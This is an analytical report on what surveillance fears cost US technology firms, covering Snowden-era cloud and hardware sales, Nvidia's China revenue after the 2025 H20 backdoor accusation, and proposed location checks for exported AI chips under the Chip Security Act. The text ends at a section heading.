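Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 27 events as independent when they fall on only 12 dates. Six of them, including those for Cisco, Hewlett-Packard, Seagate and Western Digital, are on 30 December 2013, when the news was about the NSA's catalogue of hacking tools. Anything else that moved hardware shares that day therefore counts several times. In the extreme case where companies with the same event date moved in lockstep, the uncertainty would be nearly twice as large and the 0.52% fall would not be significant on either test.

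Some of the events are also questionable. Huawei is one of the 27, although its shares do not trade on any exchange. LinkedIn appears twice within about 50 trading days, which breaks the researchers' rule that a company's events must be at least 150 trading days apart. The study dates the PRISM reports to 6 June, but the Washington Post published its story that evening, after American markets closed, so investors in those five companies could not react until the study's "day after". The sample also mixes American suppliers with targets of spying such as the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, which had no reason to lose customers over the news.

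Sinanaj and colleagues did not compare the companies with similar ones not named in the disclosures, and suggested that later researchers do so. Without such a control group, the study could miss a loss that investors expected all American technology firms to share, because part of it would show up as a fall in the market index. A three-day window also excludes the effect of anything investors learned later, such as Cisco's poor results that November. Longer windows include too much other news to be much help. Lawfare reported a panellist's remark that some affected companies' shares had risen in the months after the disclosures while others had fallen.

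The share prices are reasonable evidence that investors did not expect disastrous losses at the time. However, the prices do not rule out a loss of a few hundred million dollars a year at a large company.

### Cloud revenue and the ITIF forecast

In the high-loss case of Castro's forecast for ITIF, American firms would still have earned about $63 billion from cloud services abroad in 2016.

Two leading cloud companies, Amazon and Microsoft, together had about $22 billion in cloud revenue in their 2016 financial years, including sales to American customers. That is about a third of what Castro expected American firms to earn abroad after heavy losses. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, made up 9.0% of the company's revenue, according to Digital Commerce 360, or about $12.2 billion of the $136.0 billion in total sales that Amazon reported. Microsoft reported $9.5 billion in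 commercial cloud revenue for the year to June 2016. Google did not publish its cloud revenue separately until 2020.

The gap is not evidence of lost sales, because Castro's market totals also included advertising and the software and services of many other companies. Even so, his low forecast of losses for 2016, $11.4 billion, is more than half of what Amazon and Microsoft together earned from cloud services worldwide.

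Microsoft's commercial cloud revenue rose from $2.8 billion in fiscal 2014 to $5.8 billion in 2015 and $9.5 billion in 2016. Converge Digest reported that AWS sales in the last quarter of 2016 were 47% higher than a year earlier. Foreign customers probably didn't leave in large numbers during this growth, but the figures can't rule it out because they combine American and foreign sales.

Company accounts are little help in separating the two. Amazon reports sales by country, but it assigns AWS sales to the country of the subsidiary that made them (Amazon's notes to its 2025 accounts). A French company's purchase from an American subsidiary therefore counts as American revenue.

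Microsoft's total revenue outside the United States rose from $43.4 billion in fiscal 2014 to $50.6 billion in 2015, then fell by 12% to $44.7 billion in 2016. In 2016, Microsoft's worldwide phone revenue also dropped by $4.3 billion, and the company postponed booking $6.6 billion of revenue from Windows 10, its new operating system. The fall in foreign revenue is weak evidence of a Snowden effect, because these two changes were unrelated to surveillance and together were larger than the fall.

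### American firms' share of the European market

Market research gives a more direct test, at least for Europe. European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely changed since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold 70%, and smaller American and Asian providers have the rest.

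European providers' cloud revenue in Europe more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. By these figures, their annual revenue rose from about €3 billion to €9 billion, while non-European providers' revenue rose from about €7 billion to €52 billion.

American firms' share of the European cloud market in 2017 was at most about 71%, since European providers had 29%. It was probably close to 71%, because Asian providers sold little cloud computing in Europe at the time. That figure falls between Castro's forecast of 75% without PRISM and his low case of 65%. If his baseline was right and the European figure held for all foreign markets, American firms lost about 4 percentage points, worth $4.6 billion in 2016 on his broad definition of the market. But they lost nothing if their share would have been only 70% anyway.

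Castro's forecast of the trend was clearly wrong for Europe. He expected American firms to lose market share every year even without PRISM, and faster with it. Instead they gained up to 14 percentage points in the five years after 2017. Distrust may have slowed their growth, but whatever drove it was much stronger.

Scale probably explains much of that. Synergy estimates that American cloud providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter. *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026), a Copenhagen Economics brief commissioned by AWS, puts planned investment by European providers at a little over €45 billion over five years, or about €9 billion a year.

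These market shares are less exact than they look. Synergy has published different figures for the same years.

| Report of Synergy's figures | European share in 2017 | Later European share | Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share* | 27% | under 16% (mid-2021) | 69% |
| TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* | 27% | 13% | 72% |
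| Synergy's own release of July 2025 | 29% | 15% (2022 onwards) | 70% |

The revisions are about two percentage points. Copenhagen Economics also notes that Synergy does not disclose its data or method and seems to leave out software sold as an online service. In its release, Synergy describes the market as rented computing and storage, platforms that developers build on, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer.

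Copenhagen Economics cites the data company Statista, which uses a broader definition of the market and puts European cloud revenue in 2024 at €147 billion, more than twice Synergy's €61 billion. Castro's definition was broader still. American firms may well have a different share of each of these markets, so Synergy's percentages alone are not enough to judge his forecast.

Europe is also only part of the foreign market. American firms held about two-thirds of the worldwide cloud infrastructure market in 2025, and Chinese providers around 6%, according to the European Union's foreign policy institute, EUISS (2025). The worldwide figure includes the United States, so it is weaker evidence about foreign customers than the European figure.

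### Demand for European-owned cloud since 2025

European governments have become much keener to buy from European cloud providers. In April 2026, the European Commission awarded contracts worth up to €180 million over six years for "sovereign" cloud services, which are less exposed to foreign control (European Commission, *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement*, 2026). Germany's StackIT and France's Scaleway each won a contract, and groups led by the telecoms companies Post Telecom and Proximus won the others.

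More buyers have followed. 凤凰网's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, lists a Dutch government agreement with StackIT and tenders with sovereignty requirements from the Danish state railway, Swiss federal agencies and German public broadcasters. Airbus chose Scaleway as its sovereign cloud partner in July, according to European Cloud, a website that promotes European providers.

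So far these contracts are tiny compared with the market. The Commission's award is worth at most €30 million a year. Synergy expected the European market to grow by about 24% in 2025, to roughly €76 billion. At that size, shifting one percentage point of market share would take about 25 such contracts.

There is no sign yet of a shift in market share. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reported in November that European buyers were turning more to local providers but that the three American companies still dominated. Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026) likewise described the European alternatives as growing but far smaller. However, Synergy's 15% estimate dates from July 2025, before most of these purchases, and The Next Web (2026) was still quoting it the following April, so a small shift in 2026 could have gone unnoticed.

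Amazon reported that AWS sales grew by 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026, the fastest growth in 18 quarters. A German trade article, *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026), warns that such growth does not prove the sovereignty debate has had no effect. Suppliers of storage and infrastructure rarely publish separate figures for Europe, and the boom in AI investment, mostly in the United States, can mask weaker European sales.

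Even if European providers gain share, only part of the gain would be a late cost of the Snowden disclosures. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, raises much the same fear as PRISM did. But 凤凰网 attributes the recent change largely to President Trump's return to office, American restrictions on the use of some technology, and cloud outages. An executive at T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT business, cited the International Criminal Court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft services. Fear of being cut off is a different reason to leave than fear of spying, and encrypting customers' data would not address it.

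### How large a loss the figures could hide

American firms could have lost business because of the disclosures even while their sales and market share rose. They had 85% of the European market in 2024. If they would have had 87% without the disclosures, the difference is worth €1.2 billion a year on Synergy's figures.

Synergy's revisions are about two percentage points, so its data can't reliably show an effect of that size or smaller. Two percent of the roughly €10 billion European market in 2017 is €200 million a year. Two percent of the whole foreign market in 2016 is about $1.2 billion, using Castro's total without advertising.

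Forrester's estimate of lost cloud revenue, just over $500 million in three years, is well below this limit. It equals about 0.3 percentage points of Castro's figure for the foreign market, excluding advertising. The market-share data therefore do not show whether the loss was zero, the amount Forrester estimated, or several times that amount.

Uncertainty about what would have happened without the disclosures matters more than measurement error. An estimate of the market share American firms would otherwise have reached by 2016 could easily be five percentage points too high or too low, an error of about $3 billion a year on the same market total.

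The data are more useful for testing Castro's larger loss estimates. If American firms had lost 20 points of the European market to local suppliers by the start of 2017, European providers would have had only 7% to 9% at that point without the disclosures. In fact they still had 13% to 15% in 2022, after five more years of losing ground, so a 20-point loss is very hard to believe. Even if it had happened, it could not have lasted until 2022, because European providers' entire share was by then smaller than 20 points.

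A 10-point loss is harder to rule out. It would mean that, without the disclosures, European providers would have had 17% to 19% of the market at the start of 2017 and American firms would have reached roughly their 2021 position four years early, which seems unlikely but possible.

These tests only cover customers who chose a European provider instead, not those who stayed off the cloud altogether.

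A better test would compare American and foreign suppliers' sales to the same kinds of customer in the same countries before and after June 2013. No published study appears to do this. Data on sales by supplier, customer type and country are mostly private.

### Why export statistics don't settle it

Official trade statistics are an incomplete measure of lost foreign sales. The US government publishes exports of computer services and network equipment by destination, but these figures cover only what crosses the border, and American technology companies make many of their foreign sales without anything crossing it.

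Cisco relies on contract manufacturers, many of them outside the United States. If a factory in Mexico builds a router and ships it to Brazil, the sale adds to Cisco's revenue but not to US goods exports. If the Brazilian customer cancels, US export figures don't change. Those figures for network equipment also include other firms' products, so a fall in shipments to China would not show whose sales had fallen.

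In computer services, a sale by a company's American business to a German customer counts as a US export, but a sale by its Irish or Luxembourg subsidiary generally does not. If a cloud provider moves its European contracts to a local subsidiary, US exports fall even if it keeps every customer.

Distrust could even raise some exports. A provider that builds a data centre in Frankfurt to reassure German customers may ship American servers and switches there, and these count as exports to Germany. A rise in exports could therefore reflect a cost that the disclosures imposed on the provider.

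### Spending to keep foreign customers

Estimates of lost sales leave out the money a company spends to keep worried customers. That spending can reduce profit more than a lost sale of the same size. AWS had an operating margin of about 35% in 2025. At that margin, losing $500 million of revenue would reduce profit by about $175 million, while spending an extra $500 million to keep customers would reduce it by the full $500 million.

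The most visible spending is on data centres abroad. In 2016 AWS opened new groups of data centres in South Korea, India, Canada and the United Kingdom, and planned another in France. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now run more than 140 very large data centres in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*.

US technology firms would have built most of their foreign data centres without the disclosures, because customers get faster service from a nearby data centre. They built some in response to laws requiring companies to keep data in the country. CIO's *Two years after Snowden leaks, US tech firms still feel the backlash* reported that several governments were still pushing for such laws in 2015, and that an industry lobbyist complained about them. Governments also had other motives for these laws, such as supporting local business, so only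 part of the cost of complying can be attributed to the disclosures.

In 2015 Microsoft responded to the fear that PRISM had raised by announcing a separate German cloud, with T-Systems as a trustee that controlled access to customers' data. Microsoft's own staff could not reach the data without the trustee's permission, so that an American order to Microsoft would not be enough to obtain them. The arrangement required Microsoft to run a separate system and pay T-Systems to act as trustee.

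Microsoft stopped taking new customers for the service in 2018 and closed it in 2021. It said that the system's isolation limited what it could offer and that customers' needs had changed. The closure suggests that too few customers valued the extra protection enough to accept the drawbacks. Microsoft did not publish what the experiment cost.

American providers have since returned to the idea on a larger scale. AWS has committed €7.8 billion to a separate European Sovereign Cloud, starting in Brandenburg, Germany, according to Orange Business (2026), which sells competing services. Microsoft works through Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany. Google works through T-Systems and S3NS, its joint venture with the French defence company Thales.

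Only the extra cost of keeping Amazon's €7.8 billion sovereign cloud separate counts as damage, as with IBM's data centres abroad. If that is a tenth of the total, it comes to €780 million, more than Forrester's entire estimate of lost cloud revenue from 2014 to 2016. But Amazon is responding to the CLOUD Act and newer political worries as well as the Snowden disclosures, and its accounts don't separate the cost of reassuring customers from that of ordinary expansion.

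Partnerships also require the American company to share the income, and they make market shares harder to measure. S3NS supplies part of the Proximus group's contract with the European Commission, so Google could earn money from a purchase that was meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. The contract can count as European or American, depending on whether a researcher credits the sale to Proximus, S3NS or Google.

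## Nvidia's sales in China after the 2025 backdoor accusation

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over claims that one of its chips contained functions for tracking its location and shutting it down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims. American lawmakers were then proposing to require location checks in exported chips, so the dispute is more directly relevant to governance features than anything that followed the Snowden disclosures. The dispute's effect on sales is hard to isolate, because the US government had already stopped Nvidia from selling the chip in China that spring.

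### The dispute over the H20

The chip was the H20, a slower version of Nvidia's Hopper generation of AI processors. Washington began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 too, which halted sales. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and the government issued the first ones in August. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration wanted 15% of the proceeds but had not yet put this into a regulation by late August.

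Just over two weeks after Nvidia's announcement, the Chinese regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, asked the company to explain the alleged risks and hand over supporting documents. In its notice, the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The notice contained no technical evidence that the H20 had either. On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that the company's chips had no backdoors, "kill switches" or spyware. Nvidia (2026) repeated in a quarterly report that the H20 has no such built-in vulnerabilities.

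Bloomberg reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In mid-September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia says the Chinese government has encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from purchasing, importing or using any Nvidia data-centre products, including those designed to comply with US rules.

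On 15 September a second Chinese agency, the antitrust regulator, published a preliminary finding against Nvidia that was unrelated to backdoors. It found that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them degraded products, as US export controls required. The regulator considered this a breach of the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

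### Revenue before and after each decision

The table shows Nvidia's revenue from companies based in China and Hong Kong, taken from its quarterly filings and annual accounts. The H200 is a much more powerful Hopper chip that the US government began to license in 2026. Each quarter ends late in the last month shown. The May–Jul 2025 quarter ended on 27 July, so the regulator's summons on 31 July falls in the next row.

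| Period | Revenue from Chinese companies | Share of Nvidia's total | H20 and H200 sales to China | US decisions | Chinese decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024–Jan 2025, average quarter | $6.3bn | 19% | – | – | – |
| Feb–Apr 2025 | $9.7bn | 22% | $4.6bn | Requires a licence for the H20 (April) | – |
| May–Jul 2025 | $4.0bn | 9% | none | Promises H20 licences (July) | – |
| Aug 2025–Jan 2026, two quarters | $6.0bn | 5% | about $50m by late October | Grants H20 licences (August); eases H200 policy (January) | Summons Nvidia (31 July); discourages purchases (August onwards) |
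| Feb–Apr 2026 | $4.6bn | 6% | none | Grants first H200 licences (February) | Has yet to approve H200 imports |
| May–Jul 2026 | $7.9bn | 8% | under $0.9bn | – | Restricts H200 sales |
| Aug–Oct 2026 | – | – | $2.4bn | – | Approves some H200 imports case by case (August) |

The revenue column is a poor measure of Nvidia's sales inside China. Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where its direct customer is headquartered, so its sales to a Hong Kong company that builds servers for a client in Europe count as Chinese revenue. The column also includes gaming and workstation chips, which Nvidia can still sell in China.

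Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies nearly doubled in a year, to $7.9 billion in May to July 2026, but at least $7 billion of that came from products other than the H20 and H200. Nvidia's worldwide sales outside its data-centre business were only $7.2 billion. Unless Chinese companies bought nearly all of those products, they must also have bought data-centre equipment, either for use outside China or of kinds that the United States doesn't restrict. The column of H20 and H200 sales is therefore better evidence than the total of how the dispute affected AI chips.

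### Sales lost to US restrictions

Nvidia's sales in China fell most steeply before the accusation. Revenue from Chinese companies dropped by $5.7 billion, or 59%, between the first and second quarters of Nvidia's financial year. The second quarter ended on 27 July 2025, four days before the regulator summoned Nvidia. The end of H20 sales explains about four-fifths of the drop. The accusation came too late to have caused it, although people usually blame it. The same is true of the event usually blamed for the fall in Cisco's orders in the autumn of 2013.

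Nvidia also estimated its lost sales. In May 2025 it said that the licence requirement had prevented it from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, and that it would lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter, a total of $10.5 billion in less than four months. Nvidia opposed the restriction, so it had reason to choose a high figure. Chinese companies may also have ordered more than they needed in early 2025 because they expected a ban, in which case demand would have fallen later anyway. But the US government almost certainly caused most of this loss.

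Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 for H20s and materials it could no longer use. In its filings, it attributed the charge to the licence requirement but said that demand for the H20 had "diminished", which is odd wording because Washington had stopped customers from buying the chip. The charge should not be added to the lost revenue, because it is roughly what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on chips that would have produced that revenue.

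Statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggest that the company's decline in China began years before the accusation. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and in October that it had gone from 95% to zero. The fall to 50% happened before any Chinese regulator had publicly questioned the H20, while US rules were tightening and Chinese competitors were improving. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies still doubled from $12.3 billion to $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025, because the market was growing so fast.

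Nvidia now says it is "effectively foreclosed" from selling AI processors for Chinese data centres. It says it cannot make a competitive product that both the US and Chinese governments would approve for wide distribution.

### H20s that Washington allowed and China did not buy

From August 2025, US rules allowed Nvidia to sell some H20 chips in China, but Chinese customers bought almost none. This makes it the best period for measuring losses caused by Chinese decisions rather than US export controls.

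At the end of August, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune. It sold about $50 million under the licences, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of the quarterly filing.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that large orders had never materialised because of geopolitical issues and an increasingly competitive Chinese market. In later filings, Nvidia said the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Kress's explanation is consistent with some customers preferring a Chinese chip, and some probably did, because the H20 was by then old and deliberately weakened.

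The range also depends on what Nvidia meant by geopolitical issues. The US government had not settled how to collect its 15%, which could have delayed some sales. It had also licensed only certain customers, which probably explains part of the gap between the $2 billion to $5 billion that Nvidia thought it could ship and the $8 billion it had expected to lose in a quarter without sales. So the shortfall is a reasonable estimate of what Chinese policy, distrust and competition together cost Nvidia. This was in addition to the much larger amount that US restrictions had already cost it.

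No comparable estimate exists for November 2025 to January 2026. Applying the same range to those months would bring the six-month total to between $4 billion and $10 billion, but after President Trump announced in December that he would allow exports of the H200, any company that could wait for it had little reason to order an H20.

The accusation could also have hurt sales of Nvidia's other products. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in May to July 2025 and hardly any in the following quarter, so comparing revenue before and after the accusation mostly shows changes in the rest of its business. Revenue from Chinese companies averaged $3.0 billion a quarter in the six months after the accusation, down from $4.0 billion in the quarter before it. If the accusation caused the whole decline, it cost Nvidia another $1.9 billion in revenue. This estimate is weak because it uses a single quarter as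 the baseline and includes revenue from equipment for use outside China. Any effect was short-lived, since quarterly revenue was back above $4.5 billion by February to April 2026.

### The H200 in 2026

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the United States agreed in January to consider H200 export applications individually. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok owner ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports.

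The American licences require the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to go to the United States for inspection before Nvidia can send them to China. The United States charges a 25% tariff when they arrive, and Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of it on to its customers. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be about $600 million. The US inspection could also worry buyers who remember the interdiction reports of 2014, but it is unclear whether it has deterred any.

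Nvidia sold hardly any H200 chips to China at first. By the end of April it had no revenue from these sales and did not know whether China would allow any imports (Nvidia, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export licences, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler was apparently not holding back the sales. Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said that he had pressed staff to approve them faster.

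Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion on H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of its financial year. This was less than a tenth of the H20 charge, perhaps because Nvidia had been more careful about how many chips it made for China.

China began approving imports in August, with deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia's August forecast had assumed no sales of data-centre AI processors in China that quarter, but the approvals allowed it to sell $2.4 billion of Hopper products there. That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter, compared with about 12% in early 2025.

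On 17 November 2026, Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The US government still allows H200 sales to approved customers, while China allows only limited imports.

About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The article attributes the number to two people familiar with the matter.

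The stockpile estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's H200 sales to China from May to October came to less than $3.3 billion. If those sales covered the whole stockpile, the average price would be under $5,500 a chip, but a university paid 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each for two H200 cards in October. Either the estimate is much too high, or most of the chips were not part of the licensed sales that Nvidia reported.

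If the chips exist and Nvidia has not yet been paid for them, they represent $6 billion in revenue at $10,000 each, or $15 billion at a more realistic $25,000. This is the largest loss that anyone could attribute to the Chinese side, but the estimate relies on two anonymous sources and an assumed price.

### What Chinese companies wanted

Chinese companies were eager to buy Nvidia's chips before officials told them not to. They bought $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025 and would have taken at least $2.5 billion more. On 29 July, two days before the regulator summoned Nvidia, Reuters reported that the company had ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC because of strong Chinese demand. American proposals for location checks were already public when customers placed these orders, so the proposals alone had not deterred them.

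Orders dried up after the official guidance, and customers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that most were following instructions rather than persuaded by the regulator's warning. Once officials allowed some imports, several large internet companies each took about 10,000 H200s, and Reuters reported that technology firms wanted more than Beijing would approve. The regulator had questioned Nvidia's hardware a year earlier, though its accusation concerned a different model.

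Prices also suggest strong demand despite the backdoor accusation. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported that a quote for an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year by late October. Part of the increase reflects higher memory prices worldwide, and a quote does not show that anyone paid that price.

Some Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips abroad, including the H200s that must stay outside the mainland. Others rent computing from foreign cloud providers, and Congress is considering a bill that could prohibit this for any company with a Chinese parent. Nvidia warns that the bill could materially affect its business, which implies that the rentals are substantial. Using chips in another country gets around both American export rules and Chinese import limits, but it does little to protect a company from a backdoor, because the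 chips still process its data.

Smuggling is also evidence of demand, though it mostly concerns the period before the accusation. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Buyers of smuggled chips pay extra and usually go without manufacturer support. Nvidia says some reports of smuggling are untrue, and because smuggling is hidden, its total value is unknown, so nobody can use it to calculate how much legal revenue the restrictions cost.

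Like many companies in Forrester's 2014 survey, the Chinese companies may keep buying from a supplier they distrust. For example, they might train models on Nvidia's H200s but keep the chips away from government contracts. Nobody has published a survey that asked Chinese buyers about this.

### Official policy and distrust of the hardware

It is much harder to separate distrust from China's policy of favouring domestic chips, because the government is the source of evidence for both.

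The timing supports distrust as a cause of lost sales. Officials questioned the H20's security on 31 July and less than two weeks later were reportedly discouraging purchases, especially for government work, where spying would do the most harm. Nvidia says that the government's questions discouraged customers and that they followed American proposals for mandatory features in its chips. The regulator's notice mentioned the same proposals, which supports Nvidia's account of what prompted the questions. But Nvidia opposes such mandates and benefits from showing that even a draft bill can reduce its sales.

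Other decisions fit industrial policy better than security concerns. The guidance spread from the H20 to other Nvidia chips, although the regulator had made no public accusations about them. Reuters attributes the limits on H200 imports to Beijing's wish to rely less on American technology. A Chinese agency has also endorsed efficiency standards for data-centre chips, and Nvidia fears that these standards, which do not refer to security, could exclude its products. Officials also let ByteDance and Tencent import thousands of Nvidia chips, which would be strange if they believed that all Nvidia hardware contained a backdoor.

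The fear of a remote shutdown belongs to both categories, because it concerns both the hardware and dependence on a country that could cut China off. The United States showed in April 2025 that it could stop supplies with a letter, without any hidden function in the chip. China would therefore have good reason to support domestic manufacturers even if its engineers had inspected every H20 and found no backdoor.

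The table sets out the losses by period. They are rough and partly overlap in cause, so they should not be added up.

| Period | Lost or delayed sales | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | About $10.5bn of H20s | US licence requirement |
| August–October 2025 | About $2bn–$5bn of H20s | Chinese policy and distrust, with some competition and US delay |
| November 2025–January 2026 | No good estimate | Chinese policy and distrust, and customers waiting for the H200 |
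| February–November 2026 | Perhaps $6bn–$15bn of H200s, if the stockpile figure is right | Chinese import limits |

Distrust could account for anything from none to nearly all of the $2 billion to $5 billion in the autumn of 2025. Distrust among the companies themselves seems more likely to account for a small share, since they readily bought H200s when officials let them. Officials' own distrust may have mattered more, but they acted on it by instructing Nvidia's customers not to buy. The market penalty excludes purchases that companies wanted to make but their government blocked, whatever the government's reason.

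## How large a penalty governance features might bring for exported chips

Congress has not yet required governance features in exported AI chips, so there are no sales figures from before and after such a requirement. The closest case is the H20 dispute, but it concerned functions that Nvidia says the chip never had. Any estimate of the market penalty therefore has to combine percentages from the years after 2013 with assumptions about how buyers would see the features.

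### What a buyer would notice

Location verification would change the least for a buyer. In the most discussed version, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. Its owner could delay the reply but not speed it up. To fake a closer location, the owner would need a harder attack, such as extracting the chip's signing key and answering from another machine near the server.

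*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the legislation by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's campaign arm, says this method can place a chip within about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says it can place a chip within about 20 miles at best, a figure it attributes to a Georgetown University research centre. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The method also does not show who is using the chip, so it cannot detect a Chinese company renting it remotely.

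The buyer would have to run some extra software and let the chip answer signals from outside. This is a small burden for most cloud companies, but a problem for data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security. Those data centres would need inspections instead.

A licence that has to be renewed would be much more noticeable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group that opposes the idea, describes a January 2024 proposal from the research organisation RAND in which each licence would allow a chip a set amount of processing before the user needed a new one. A buyer would have to trust the issuer to keep renewing the licence for as long as the chip was in use, because the issuer could cut the buyer off by refusing.

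RAND also proposed limiting the number or type of other chips that a chip can communicate with. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so this limit would prevent a buyer from combining small purchases into a training cluster. It might not affect a hospital running an existing model on eight chips.

The post-2013 record mostly concerns customers who feared spying, so it is more relevant to location checks than to renewable licences or limits on linking. Those two features would make customers fear losing the use of a product, which is closer to what has worried European cloud customers since 2025.

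### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Current legislation focuses on location. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Companies with export licences would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The department would then study further features, including ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, and could later make them compulsory.

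The U.S. House's July 2025 redraft, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), was milder. It allowed a year instead of 180 days and did not require signals from the chip. An exporter could also comply through regular inspections, or through certificates from an American company that kept secure control of the chips. The redraft added that nothing in it directed the department to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. It also did not direct the department to require location hardware. But it kept the second stage, in which the department could require improved mechanisms after a study.

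The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed. The bill was not yet law on 5 December.

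The final terms could differ from the earlier drafts. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that exporters would still have a choice of methods. In June 2026, the bill's House sponsor offered a version for the defence bill. That version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, opened with an assessment of possible mechanisms.

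Another measure in the same package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. If both measures pass, location checks would mostly affect buyers outside China.

The Commerce Department has tightened its own rules. Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that, since 19 November 2026, data centres abroad have needed a US licence to supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the new rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

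### Nvidia's own location software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence, without waiting for Congress. Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines data from the servers with signal delays.

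Nvidia did not give a start date for the tool or list the chips it would cover. According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which would leave out the H200.

The software was optional until then, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Some customers are therefore willing to run it, but only on a small share of chips. Even at $50,000 of revenue per chip, Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in August to October 2026 corresponds to more than 2 million chips, so the covered chips would be under 5% of one quarter's sales. Customers may also have installed the software for other functions, such as monitoring faults, and many other customers may simply not have bothered to install it.

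### The case for a large penalty

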